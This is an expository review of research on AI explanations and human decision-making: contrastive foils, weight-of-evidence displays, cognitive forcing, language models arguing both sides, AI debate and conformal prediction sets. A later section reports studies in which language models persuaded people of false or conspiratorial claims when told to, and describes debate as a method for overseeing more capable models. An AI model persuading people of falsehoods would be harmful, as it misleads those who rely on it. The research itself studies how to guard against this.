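Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 adults in the United States and kept 628, after removing people who answered suspiciously fast, took very long breaks or showed other signs of not doing the task properly. Each participant first chose exercises for five fictional people without help, then made 14 choices with whatever help their group received, and then five more without help. The simulated AI gave the expert model's answer in ten of the 14 assisted tasks and a wrong answer in the other four.

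The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. In this table, later accuracy is the share of correct answers participants gave in the last five tasks, adjusted for how well they did in the first five. Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that participants followed.

| Group | What participants saw | Later accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No recommendation | 0.32 | – |
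| One-sided | Reasons for the recommended exercise | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Random foil | Comparison with a randomly chosen exercise | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Own answer | Comparison with the participant's first answer | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Predicted foil | Comparison with the likely human choice | 0.47 | 0.58 |

People whose explanations compared the AI's choice with their own predicted choice did significantly better on a test afterwards than people who had read one-sided explanations. The difference was 0.08, or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. That gain is modest, but participants had read only 14 short explanations. They took the test immediately, so nobody knows whether the gain would last a week. The one-sided group did not do significantly better than the group with no AI.

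Participants learned more without making significantly worse decisions during the assisted tasks. Their accuracy was 0.56 when explanations compared the AI's choice with their predicted choice, 0.58 when explanations were one-sided, and 0.31 with no AI. Still, participants would have scored 0.71 if they had accepted every recommendation.

It is harder to say why the predicted foil helped, because the two kinds of explanation differed in more than the contrast. GPT-4 wrote the one-sided explanations from a description of the person, the recommended exercise and the types of criteria the expert considers, but without calculated differences. For Natalie, it wrote that pilates suits her fitness, serves both her goals and usually takes place indoors in a group. The contrastive explanation mentions neither intensity nor her preferences, presumably because pilates had no advantage over resistance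 training on either. So participants who read the one-sided version got a longer list of reasons, some of which applied equally well to the exercise they may have had in mind.

Explanations with a random foil had the same format and came from the same calculation as those with a predicted foil, yet the random-foil group's later accuracy was only 0.02 above that of the one-sided group. This suggests that most of the benefit came from choosing a sensible foil. The direct comparison is weaker evidence, since accuracy was 0.47 with predicted foils and 0.41 with random ones, with a p-value of 0.09 after correction for multiple tests. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference was small because even a random exercise from their list met some of the person's needs. A treatment picked at random for a patient would usually be absurd, so a good foil might matter more in medicine.

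The benefit also depended on participants' open-minded thinking, which a questionnaire measured as their willingness to weigh evidence against their own beliefs. High scorers reached 0.52 after seeing predicted foils. Low scorers reached 0.42, close to what both groups achieved with one-sided explanations.

### When both options on the screen were wrong

When the AI was wrong, the foil was wrong too, so the identical overreliance of 0.58 can't show that alternatives fail to protect people from bad advice. To make the AI's errors believable, the researchers had it recommend the most popular wrong exercise according to the human model, and the foil became the next most popular wrong one. If the AI wrongly recommended resistance training for Natalie, for example, the foil might have been swimming, and the correct exercise, Pilates, would have appeared only in the drop-down list.

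The researchers made sure that the AI always supported its recommendations with true facts, for example that resistance training builds more muscle than swimming. A participant who read such an explanation carefully could only have confirmed that the recommended exercise was better than the foil. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that people were comparing two poor choices, and call for a test in which the foil is better than the recommendation.

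Their appendix gives some reason to think that a correct foil would have helped. Among participants who rejected the recommendation, those who saw the foil chose it more often than those in the one-sided group, who never saw it. Random foils attracted participants about as much as predicted ones. If the foil had been correct, some of these participants would presumably have answered correctly. But a foil that is also wrong can lead a participant who has rightly doubted the AI to another wrong answer. When the recommendation was wrong, participants across the AI groups got only 14% of answers right, whereas people with no AI got 29% right on the same tasks. Slightly under 60% of the AI groups' answers followed the wrong recommendation, so more than a quarter must have been some other wrong exercise.

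A new experiment would also have to account for the fact that the contrast module always argues for the recommended exercise. If the AI were wrong and the foil right, the user would see the correct answer with an explanation of why it was inferior. Seeing the foil might help a user who was already leaning toward it choose correctly, or the explanation might lead her to reject it.

Some participants would have chosen the popular wrong exercise without any advice, so 0.58 probably overstates how often the AI misled them. Underreliance led to at least as many wrong answers. Participants in the AI groups had an average accuracy of 0.56, or about 7.8 of the 14 tasks right. Only about 0.6 of those came from the four tasks with bad advice, which leaves about 7.3 right answers in the ten tasks where the AI was correct. The average participant therefore went against good advice almost three times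 and followed bad advice slightly more than twice.

### Who chooses the foil

In the exercise study, the foil (the option compared with the AI's choice) came from a model of other people. A designer could instead use the AI's second choice, an official guideline or the user's own first answer.

The runner-up takes no extra work to find, because the system has already scored it, and it shows how close the decision was. But it may resemble the winner too much to be informative. In the original list of 59 exercises, the expert's best choices for a person typically included two or three similar ones, such as pilates and yoga. Somebody who has resistance training in mind learns little from an explanation of why pilates ranked above yoga. An option that a rule excluded, like supplier C, may never appear as a runner-up.

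When the researchers simulated 1,000 fictional people, the predicted human choice and the runner-up were the same exercise about 63% of the time. None of the five groups received the runner-up as a foil, so the experiment doesn't show whether predicting the human choice is worth the extra work compared with using the runner-up.

In medicine, a guideline is a natural foil for the AI's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues cite interviews by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians wanted a system to compare its suggestions with the existing standard of care. This comparison requires an accepted guideline, which many decisions lack. It also doesn't help a clinician who has already ruled out the standard treatment, perhaps because the patient tried it last year.

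If users answer first, the AI's choice can be compared with their actual choice instead of a predicted one. Participants who answered first learned about as much as those who saw a comparison with a predicted choice. Their first answers improved during the assisted tasks, and even the wrong ones moved up the expert's ranking. But they felt less competent, less free and less connected to the AI than participants who saw a comparison before deciding.

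Their overreliance of 0.59 is surprising, because earlier studies with one-sided explanations found that people follow bad advice less often after giving their own answer. The researchers suggest that an explanation aimed directly at the user's answer is more persuasive. The design may also have contributed, because participants whose first answer matched the recommendation received a one-sided explanation supporting it. The AI's errors were popular wrong answers, so some participants must have read arguments for a mistake they had already made. The narrow definition of overreliance would exclude those cases, because the participant was already wrong.

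A prediction spares the user the extra step, but it needs data on how people choose without help, and it can be wrong about the individual. In one test, the human model's top choice was correct for 60% of fictional people, while the average person was correct only 30% of the time. Averaging over many people had cancelled out individual errors, so the model described the group better than it described any one person. Whenever the model's top choice matched the expert model's, the researchers used its second choice as the foil. The screen presented the foil as what "many people" would choose, a claim that was sometimes weakly supported and had no basis in the random group.

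A model of one user's past choices could predict her choices better. Buçinca and colleagues recommend trying this, but the model would need regular updates, and once the system is in use, her recorded choices will partly reflect its advice. The human model also predicts what people choose before they see a recommendation, and seeing one may change which alternative they think of. In the window-opening experiment by Besch and Gerstenberg, the outcome itself changed which alternative came to mind. Someone who would have picked resistance training may wonder, after seeing pilates recommended, why the system did not suggest aerobics.

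Whoever chooses the foil can choose one that is easy to beat. Besch and Gerstenberg suspect that people who answer a "why" question tend to choose foils for which they have a coherent explanation. A company that wants customers to accept its recommendations has a stronger motive to choose a weak one. Users may not notice, since participants who saw a random foil felt as free to choose as participants with no AI, and freer than those who read one-sided explanations. Apparently, a weak alternative can make people feel that they have a choice even when it gives them little to choose from. The simplest protection is to let the user replace the suggested foil with another option and repeat the subtraction. In the exercise system, this would take almost no computation because every exercise already has a score.

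### How much the foil changes the explanation

This effort is worthwhile only if different foils produce different explanations, as in the example of Elizabeth's door. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) describes a method that lets a user ask why a neural network labelled the subject of a biography as a dentist rather than an accountant, or as a dentist rather than a surgeon.

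In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's own explanations change in this way. They used 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. Some annotators marked the words that showed why the person was, say, a nurse, and others marked those that showed why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. Three people annotated each biography for each question.

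The contrastive question reduced the number of marked words from eight to four on average. In one surgeon's biography, annotators marked "medical degree" only when the question named no alternative. Otherwise the two sets of words were much alike. Annotators agreed with each other about as well whether they had answered the same question or different ones. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain by contrast, which counts against the strongest form of Miller's claim.

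I would not read too much into that for recommendations, and neither do they. -- 

The annotators justified labels that someone else had assigned and made no decisions of their own. The labels covered only five occupations, and a word like "dental" identifies a dentist whatever the alternative is. Agreement was lowest for physicians, whose biographies contain few such words.

The same study compared contrastive and ordinary explanations of three kinds of language model. For the contrastive kind, the researchers subtracted the score of the alternative label, or foil, from the score of the chosen label and traced the difference back to the words of the text. In tasks with only two possible labels, the two kinds of explanation were almost identical, because the score for one label already reflects the only alternative. When the labels were five occupations, the explanations were still similar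 for most models, and for RoBERTa they were more alike when the model clearly favoured its first choice over its second. This suggests that naming the foil matters most when there are several options and the top two are close, which is also when the person deciding has most reason to ask about it.

### Why one film ranks above another

Subtraction gives an exact answer in the exercise system because each score is a sum over a list of criteria. Many recommender systems have no such list, and a user's past choices can jointly affect the ranking. Varasteh and colleagues therefore look for past choices whose removal reverses the order of two items.

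In one example, a film recommender ranks *Alien* above *Braveheart*. *Braveheart* would come first if *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* were removed from the user's profile. Other science fiction films in the profile, such as *Apollo 13*, matter much less, which the user could hardly have guessed. If a housemate watched those three films on her account, the explanation gives her a good reason to ignore the ranking.

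To find the films, the researchers train a second network that scores each past choice by how much it helped the first item outrank the second. They remove the highest-scoring choices, a tenth of the profile at a time, and rerun the recommender after each step until the order reverses. This method is quick, but it can miss a smaller set of choices whose removal would also reverse the order.

The method was tested on film, music and Pinterest data with two recommenders, comparing each user's top item with a random one from the next nine. A network trained on pairs found a reversal for 77% to 92% of users. A simpler version, which explained each item separately and then looked for past choices that supported the first item but not the second, succeeded for 63% to 82%. Explaining the two items separately therefore worked less well than explaining them as a pair.

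Even the better version had to remove 7 to 24 past choices on average, depending on the data and the recommender. Few users would want to read a list of 24 films, so Varasteh and colleagues propose summarising long lists, for example by telling a user that one superhero film ranked above another because she had watched 25 Marvel films. They have not yet tested any of these explanations on users.

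A user may learn little from hearing that the ranking would differ if she had never watched very popular films such as *Titanic* and *Star Wars*. When the researchers excluded the most popular 15% of items from the explanations, the share of users with an explanation fell from 93% to 81% in the best case and from 87% to 24% in the worst. For some pairs of items, no change to the user's profile may be enough to reverse the ranking. A recommender trained on the tastes of the general American audience will probably rank *Barbie* above Abbas Kiarostami's *A Taste of Cherry* for almost anyone, and the accurate explanation is then that *Barbie* is far more popular.

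## House prices and fact-checking: evidence for and against each option

The exercise system's explanations supported its choice even when that choice was wrong. Miller (2023) thinks most explainable AI has this fault. His earlier review had persuaded many researchers that explanations should be contrastive, but in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* he describes contrastive explanation as a way of talking someone into a recommendation. It gives the evidence for the system's choice and against the others, so a user who suspects that another option is right gets no help in checking it.

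Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always says which decision is right, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what the person has in mind and lists what speaks for and against it. She does the same for any other idea but never recommends one. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, three chose Bluster. This is weak evidence, because the names make Prudence sound like the better choice.

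The main argument for giving evidence for and against each option is that a recommendation tends to fix attention on one option, so the person looks for evidence about that option and neglects the rest. Experts, however, usually think of a few likely options by intuition and then examine them one at a time, according to research by the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues. Miller also cites a study by Rudolph in which trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

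A decision aid should therefore supply evidence for and against whichever options the person is weighing. Miller calls this approach evaluative AI and gives the example of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, without recommending one. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour, its location on the back, the scarring and the occasional bleeding support this diagnosis. The asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against it. She can then examine melanoma in the same way, or compare any two diagnoses.

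Miller admits that evidence takes more effort to read than a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He intends evaluative AI for rare, important decisions for which someone is accountable. He also admits that evaluative AI does not help determine how much an outcome matters to anyone. This is a large gap for the buyer in the supplier example, who has to decide how much price matters.

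### Putting a number on a piece of evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a working system. They used a measure called weight of evidence, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good and follows from Bayes' rule. Let *h* be a hypothesis, such as "this house sold for a high price", and *x* an observation, such as "it has a fireplace". Bayes' rule gives the probability of *h* after the observation as P(*x* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*x*). The probability of "not *h*" has the same form, so dividing one by the other removes P(*x*):

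odds of *h* after *x* = odds of *h* before *x* × P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the last fraction. It is positive if the observation supports the hypothesis and negative if the observation counts against it. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the weight is the amount the observation adds to the log of the odds.

Suppose there are three price bands with equal numbers of houses, and 60% of houses in the high band have a fireplace, compared with 20% of the others. The weight of a fireplace for the high band is ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3, or about 1.1. Before we know whether a house has a fireplace, the probability that it is in the high band is one third, or odds of 1 to 2. Finding a fireplace triples the odds to 3 to 2, a probability of 0.6.

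The same fireplace has a different weight for each band. This table assumes that 30% of medium houses and 10% of low ones have a fireplace, which makes 20% for the two bands together:

| Hypothesis | Share with a fireplace | Share in the other two bands | Weight of evidence | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.60 | 0.20 | +1.10 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.3 |
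| Low | 0.10 | 0.45 | −1.50 | 0.1 |

Someone who sees only the first row learns that the fireplace supports a high price. The other rows show that it also nearly rules out a low price but leaves a medium price quite possible.

To combine observations, the system adds their weights. If the house is also old, and old houses are half as common in the high band as elsewhere, its age contributes ln 0.5, or −0.69. Together the two observations multiply the odds by 1.5, and the probability of the high band is 0.43. But adding is correct only if the observations are unrelated, both within the band and outside it. Well-built houses are probably more likely to have good kitchens, so adding both weights would count some evidence twice.

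A weight of evidence measures only how strongly an observation points to an answer, unlike the weights in the supplier example, which reflect what the buyer cares about. Le and colleagues suggest that an expert could multiply each weight of evidence by a second number for importance. A doctor might set that number to zero for dense hair in a photograph of a skin lesion, because hair has no bearing on the diagnosis even if the model has learned to use it. This lets her correct the model, but the total then no longer follows from Bayes' rule.

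### Guessing the price of a house

Le and colleagues recruited 302 people online and showed them 12 houses from real sales in Ames, Iowa. Participants learned each house's construction quality, age, location, kitchen quality and number of fireplaces, and whether it had central air conditioning. They then divided 100 points among low, medium and high price bands to show how likely they thought each was. A simple classifier had learned how to weigh these features from other sales. The researchers chose the houses so that the classifier was wrong about six of them, sometimes with high confidence.

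One group saw the classifier's pick with the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the pick, so they did not know which band the evidence concerned. The third group could look up the evidence for and against all three bands, again without seeing the pick.

| What participants saw | Overreliance | Underreliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pick and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
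| Evidence for the hidden pick only | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for all three bands, pick hidden | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

The Brier score measures whether people's confidence fits their results, and lower is better. It is the squared difference between the probability a person gave to her answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Someone who is 70% sure scores 0.09 when right and 0.49 when wrong. The group with evidence for all three bands had a significantly better average score than either of the other groups and took about 18 minutes, no longer than they did.

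In the last two groups, "reliance" means only that a participant's answer matched an AI pick she never saw. The evidence may have convinced her, or she may have guessed the same band without it. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

Overreliance was practically the same whether people saw evidence for one band or for three, so the drop from 73.9% seems to come from hiding the pick. The extra evidence did make the classifier more useful when it was right, reducing underreliance from 41.3% to 24.4%. That advantage is real, but the comparison overstates it because evidence for a single unnamed band is very hard to use. A fourth group that saw the pick together with the evidence for all three bands would have been more informative, because it would have shown whether people still focus on the recommended band when the case for the alternatives is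 on the same screen.

People also may not have made better decisions, because a Brier score can improve when people are less sure of their wrong answers, even if they get no more answers right. Anyone who always gave 50 points to their chosen band would have scored 0.25 whichever bands they chose, which is better than the average of all three groups.

The reliance figures give a rough idea of how many answers were right. Compared with people who saw the pick, those who saw evidence for all bands avoided about 1.2 more of the classifier's six mistakes but lost 0.4 more of its six right answers. Because there were three bands, someone who avoided the classifier's mistake could still choose the other wrong band. If half of the avoided mistakes became right answers, the net gain was 0.2 houses out of 12. The paper's formula seems to count any wrong answer on those six houses as overreliance,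 in which case every avoided mistake became a right answer and the net gain was 0.8 houses.

Either gain depends on a classifier that is wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a better classifier, the plain recommendation would produce more right answers once the error rate fell below about 39% on the first reading or 24% on the second. Few companies would sell a system that was wrong in about a quarter of cases, although a system can be that inaccurate on the difficult cases where people most want help.

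### When the evidence pointed to the wrong band

In a second experiment, another 95 people judged the same houses and explained their choices. On ten of the 12 houses, those with evidence for all three bands mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did. One exception was a house for which low and medium had similar support. Several people noticed this and either said they could not decide between the two or relied on what they knew about houses. A single recommendation would not have shown how close the two bands were.

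People who saw the AI's recommendation tended to check it against the facts about the house. One person rejected a recommendation because the house was very old and the model didn't seem to have accounted for its age.

For another house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw the evidence on every price band chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence, though the display accurately showed the weights the classifier had used to reach its answer. Something other than the six facts may have raised the price.

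The evidence about each price band came from the same classifier, so when it was wrong about the house, it was wrong in all three columns. Hiding the classifier's pick did not help either, because readers could infer it from the column with the most positive evidence. Showing evidence for every option can reveal that a model is uncertain between two answers, but it does not reveal when the model is confident and wrong. To catch that kind of error, the user needs information that the model did not have.

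### Making people think before they see the advice

Hiding a recommendation while showing its evidence is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think about a decision before they can take the advice. Doctors use similar methods, such as checklists or a compulsory pause, to avoid hasty diagnoses.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In one design, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they answered first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. The third made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. Other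 participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it right away and 48% of the time if they had a forcing design. The forcing designs raised the share who found the right ingredient in these meals from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% among people who had no AI.

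Across all meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Losses when the AI was right must therefore have offset nearly all the gains when it was wrong. The averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. This resembles the house-price experiment, in which hiding the pick reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

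Participants also found the forcing designs more complicated, and the people who coped best with the AI's mistakes tended to trust and like the system less. A company that judged its designs by customer satisfaction would therefore probably drop the ones that protected people from those mistakes.

The benefits also varied with how much a person enjoys thinking hard, as measured by a short questionnaire. Both high and low scorers got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, high scorers improved from 2% to 11%, while the rise from 3% to 6% among low scorers was not significant.

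Miller objects that this is still Bluster, only pausing before giving an opinion. Someone who wanted to replace the rice and then reads why the AI would replace the beans learns nothing about their own choice. The 2021 results can't confirm that this is why forcing had so little effect, because no group received evidence about its own choice. In the exercise study, one group did see its first answer compared with the AI's, but it still followed bad advice about as often as the other groups.

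### Evidence from photographs and videos

Unlike the facts about a house, which fit in a short table, a medical image has to be broken down into features before anyone can weigh them. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this for skin lesions. A neural network finds features in the image, and a weight-of-evidence calculation replaces the network's last layer. The doctor selects one of seven diagnoses and sees how strongly each feature counts for or against it.

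The change did not reduce accuracy. In tests on 140 images with one common type of network, the new version had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms) of 80.6 out of 100, compared with 80.3 for the original. But one version of the tool labels its features only by number, so a doctor has to work out from example images what "Feature 3" might be. The tests measured the accuracy of the diagnoses and did not involve doctors.

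In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) observed clinicians. For 18 months they followed a team in Norway that was developing software to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lasting movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried the software with nine infants. The hospital allowed the team to reveal the estimate only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment.

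The developers had expected questions about how the neural network worked. When asked what explanations they needed, the clinicians couldn't say, so the team showed them only a risk percentage to see what they would ask. The model estimated the first infant's risk at 1%, and the clinicians agreed and had no questions. The estimate for the second infant was also 1%, but the clinicians had noticed slightly worrying signs. One of them, Hanne, asked if she could see what the model had detected in the video.

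By the third infant, the team had made a graph that showed the risk for each five seconds of video. The overall estimate was 8%, higher than the clinicians expected, and the graph rose near the end. They replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing by itself.

The eighth infant was the hardest test. The software gave a risk of 76%, while the clinicians had judged it to be low. Hanne wondered what she had missed, so she watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements more formally. The infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to keep a closer watch.

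Sporsem and colleagues interpret the graph as evaluative AI because it let the clinicians test the estimate against their own judgment. The graph meets only part of Miller's description, because the software announced an answer and offered evidence about only one condition. The clinicians also had to spend extra time on the videos. Sporsem and colleagues think this is worthwhile when the stakes are high, but it would disappoint a hospital that had bought the software to save time.

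A more serious problem is that the graph shows when the estimate was high but not why. The clinicians inferred for themselves that the clenched fist was the reason, and the network may have reacted to something else in those seconds. Sporsem and colleagues warn that such a graph can create an illusion of understanding, in which clinicians believe the software reasons as they do and give it too much weight. They add that a clinician who disagrees with the software may assume she has missed something, which was Hanne's first thought about the eighth infant. The study did not measure whether the graph made the clinicians more accurate. One of its authors may also profit if the software reaches the market.

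### Asking a language model to argue both sides

A language model can argue for any option without calculating weights. The obvious way to get evidence for and against a claim is to ask the model for both.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tried this with fact-checking. They recruited 80 people, 16 in each of five groups, and gave each person 20 claims to judge as true or false. The claims were hard to judge because they came from a game in which players try to fool each other with statements based on Wikipedia. One group had no help, and another read ten passages from Wikipedia. A third read a short explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) of why the claim was true or false. These explanations gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims. A fourth read two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and one that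 it was false. The fifth saw both the passages and the single explanation.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and single explanation | 87% | 43% |

Compared with reading a single explanation, reading both sides raised accuracy by 21 points on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong and lowered it by 14 points on those it got right. Two explanations are therefore better than one only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time, and here it was wrong on 22% of claims. People who read both sides were right on roughly 69% of all claims, compared with 74% for those who read a single explanation. Reading both sides also did not help significantly more than reading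 the Wikipedia passages, which took people 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a single explanation.

Participants mostly said they chose the side with the more convincing argument, but the wrong side could be convincing too. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for games won. ChatGPT supported the claim by writing that he did rank third, while the opposing explanation correctly put him fifth. Both explanations were fluent, and a reader who knew nothing about baseball had no way to tell which was right.

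Sometimes ChatGPT's argument for the wrong answer refuted itself. For example, it argued against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by saying that Neptune has 14. In other cases the model ignored its instructions and gave the same verdict on both sides, which readers took as a sign that it had no good argument for the other verdict. These mistakes helped people choose correctly. A 2026 model would presumably make fewer of them, so it might write a better case for the wrong answer than GPT-3.5 could.

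Newer models can persuade people of false claims when someone asks them to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. The model shifted average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. But large changes of mind were more common when it argued against, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments. This suggests that a person is safer if she hears a reply to the model's argument, preferably before she decides.

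### Two models in front of a human judge

In a debate, each side can reply to the other. Researchers first proposed debates between AI systems to supervise models that know more than the people checking them. The hope is that a false argument is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for its weak points.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science fiction stories. Two copies of a language model could read the story, and each defended a different answer for three rounds. A human judge who could not read the story then chose between the answers. The models could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that appeared in it. For comparison, other judges questioned a single model that defended one answer, which was wrong half the time.

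Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single model and 60% with no help. After a debate, they also had a better sense of when they were likely to be wrong.

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments at a time and keeping the one most likely to win over a judge. When the judges were other language models, this made them more accurate in debates but less accurate when only one model argued. This suggests that a more persuasive adviser is dangerous unless it has an equally persuasive opponent.

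These judges did much better than the fact-checkers who read both sides, probably in part because they could trust the marked quotations. In the Joe Torre example, a verified quotation about his rank would have settled the question. The result also depends on models that argue for wrong answers half the time. On similar questions, a language model that could read the story chose the right answer 92.5% of the time, so a person who accepted all its answers would have been right more often than the judges. A debate is worth holding when the person deciding has reason to think the model may be wrong or dishonest.

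Later experiments removed the hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that debate helped in earlier studies when the debaters could read something the judge could not, but had no consistent benefit otherwise. They tested 507 people in five experiments on scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement and said how confident they were. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

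Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a significant improvement. With a single adviser, who also argued for an assigned answer, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The two groups are hard to compare, though, because they started from different levels. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to hold a mistaken view of the subject, and the debate group began below 50%, so random guessing would also have improved its accuracy. With an average of about a hundred people per experiment, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance.

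Some of the other results are more useful to someone deciding alone. People who were unsure at the start gained more from the debate, and those who were very confident after it were more often right. When the researchers combined several judges in a weighted vote, accuracy went from 45.8% to 65.3%. To test whether people had learned anything general, they asked about a related point that the debate had not covered. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

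Debate seems much weaker when the judge has no verified quotations and must rely on the models' claims. Someone who asks a chatbot to argue both sides of an unfamiliar question and checks nothing is in a similar position. The judges in these experiments also had an advantage that this person may lack, because one of their two answers was always true.

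## Short lists instead of a single pick

A list of a system's two or three leading options may leave out the right one, whereas the debates always included it. Still, a list shows the person alternatives that a single recommendation would not, so she doesn't have to think of them herself. A US rule on medical software also favours lists of options.

### Explaining the second answer too

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether people do better when an AI explains its top two answers rather than only the first. One group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, another did the same with book reviews, and a third answered 20 four-option logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions),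 so that simply following it would not be the best strategy.

Each group had about 100 people. One group saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. A second also saw an explanation of that answer, and a third saw explanations of the top two answers. For the reviews, software highlighted the words that most influenced each answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers shortened a test-preparation book's explanations of the right answers and wrote equally polished arguments for the wrong ones.

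On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was more accurate than the AI alone. With an explanation added, they were right 88% of the time. In none of the three tasks did people do significantly better or worse with two answers explained than with one. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining only the first answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, which roughly cancelled the gain when it was right.

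Another group saw the second explanation, which argued against the AI's answer, only when the AI was unsure. For the reviews, this meant the half on which the AI was less confident, which included seven of its eight mistakes. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was right about the other 18 reviews in that half, and people who doubted it more were bound to get some of those wrong.

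The experiment only partly tests short lists. A review has two possible verdicts, so the second answer was the opposite of the first. The logic questions did have a shortlist of two options out of four, but the display scaled the AI's confidence in those two to add up to 100%, so a reader could easily conclude that one of them had to be right.

### Building a list with a known error rate

A list of two options is too long when a model's confidence in one answer is high, and may be too short when it is low. A prediction set is a list that varies in length from case to case and is built to contain the right option at a chosen rate. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which works with any model that gives each option a probability or some other score.

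Suppose a hospital wants lists that contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time. It has known diagnoses for 99 past cases that were not used to train the model.

1. The hospital runs the model on each past case and subtracts the probability it gave the true diagnosis from 1. A result near 0 means the model was confident of the truth, and a result near 1 means it had almost dismissed it.
2. It sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. Suppose this is 0.8.
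3. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.8, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.2.

If the model gives four diagnoses probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the list contains the first two. With probabilities of 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, it contains only the first, and with 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, it contains all four.

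The method works because the new patient's true diagnosis also has a result of this kind, although nobody knows it yet. If she resembles the past patients, her result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90 places. If it does, it can't exceed the 90th past result, so the true diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but an inaccurate model often gives the true diagnosis a low probability, so the method has to include less probable diagnoses and the lists get longer.

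The guarantee is an average over patients like those in the past cases and does not apply to any one patient. In the first example, the model gives the two listed diagnoses a combined probability of only 0.80. The average could be 90% even if the lists contained the right diagnosis for 97% of the easier four-fifths of patients and 62% of the harder fifth. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) warn in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that the guarantee may not hold for the cases with long lists, where a doctor most needs help.

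If the hospital starts treating many more children, the past cases no longer represent its patients and the guarantee no longer holds, but nothing on the screen shows this. The long-run rate also depends on which past cases happened to be chosen. With only 99, it could easily be 87% or 93%.

The purchasing system from the supplier example has a more basic problem, which is that past choices of supplier may have had no right answer to record. The company could use the suppliers that past buyers chose as the right answers, but its lists would then usually contain the supplier a past buyer would have picked, which is not necessarily the best one.

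### Lists that people have to choose from

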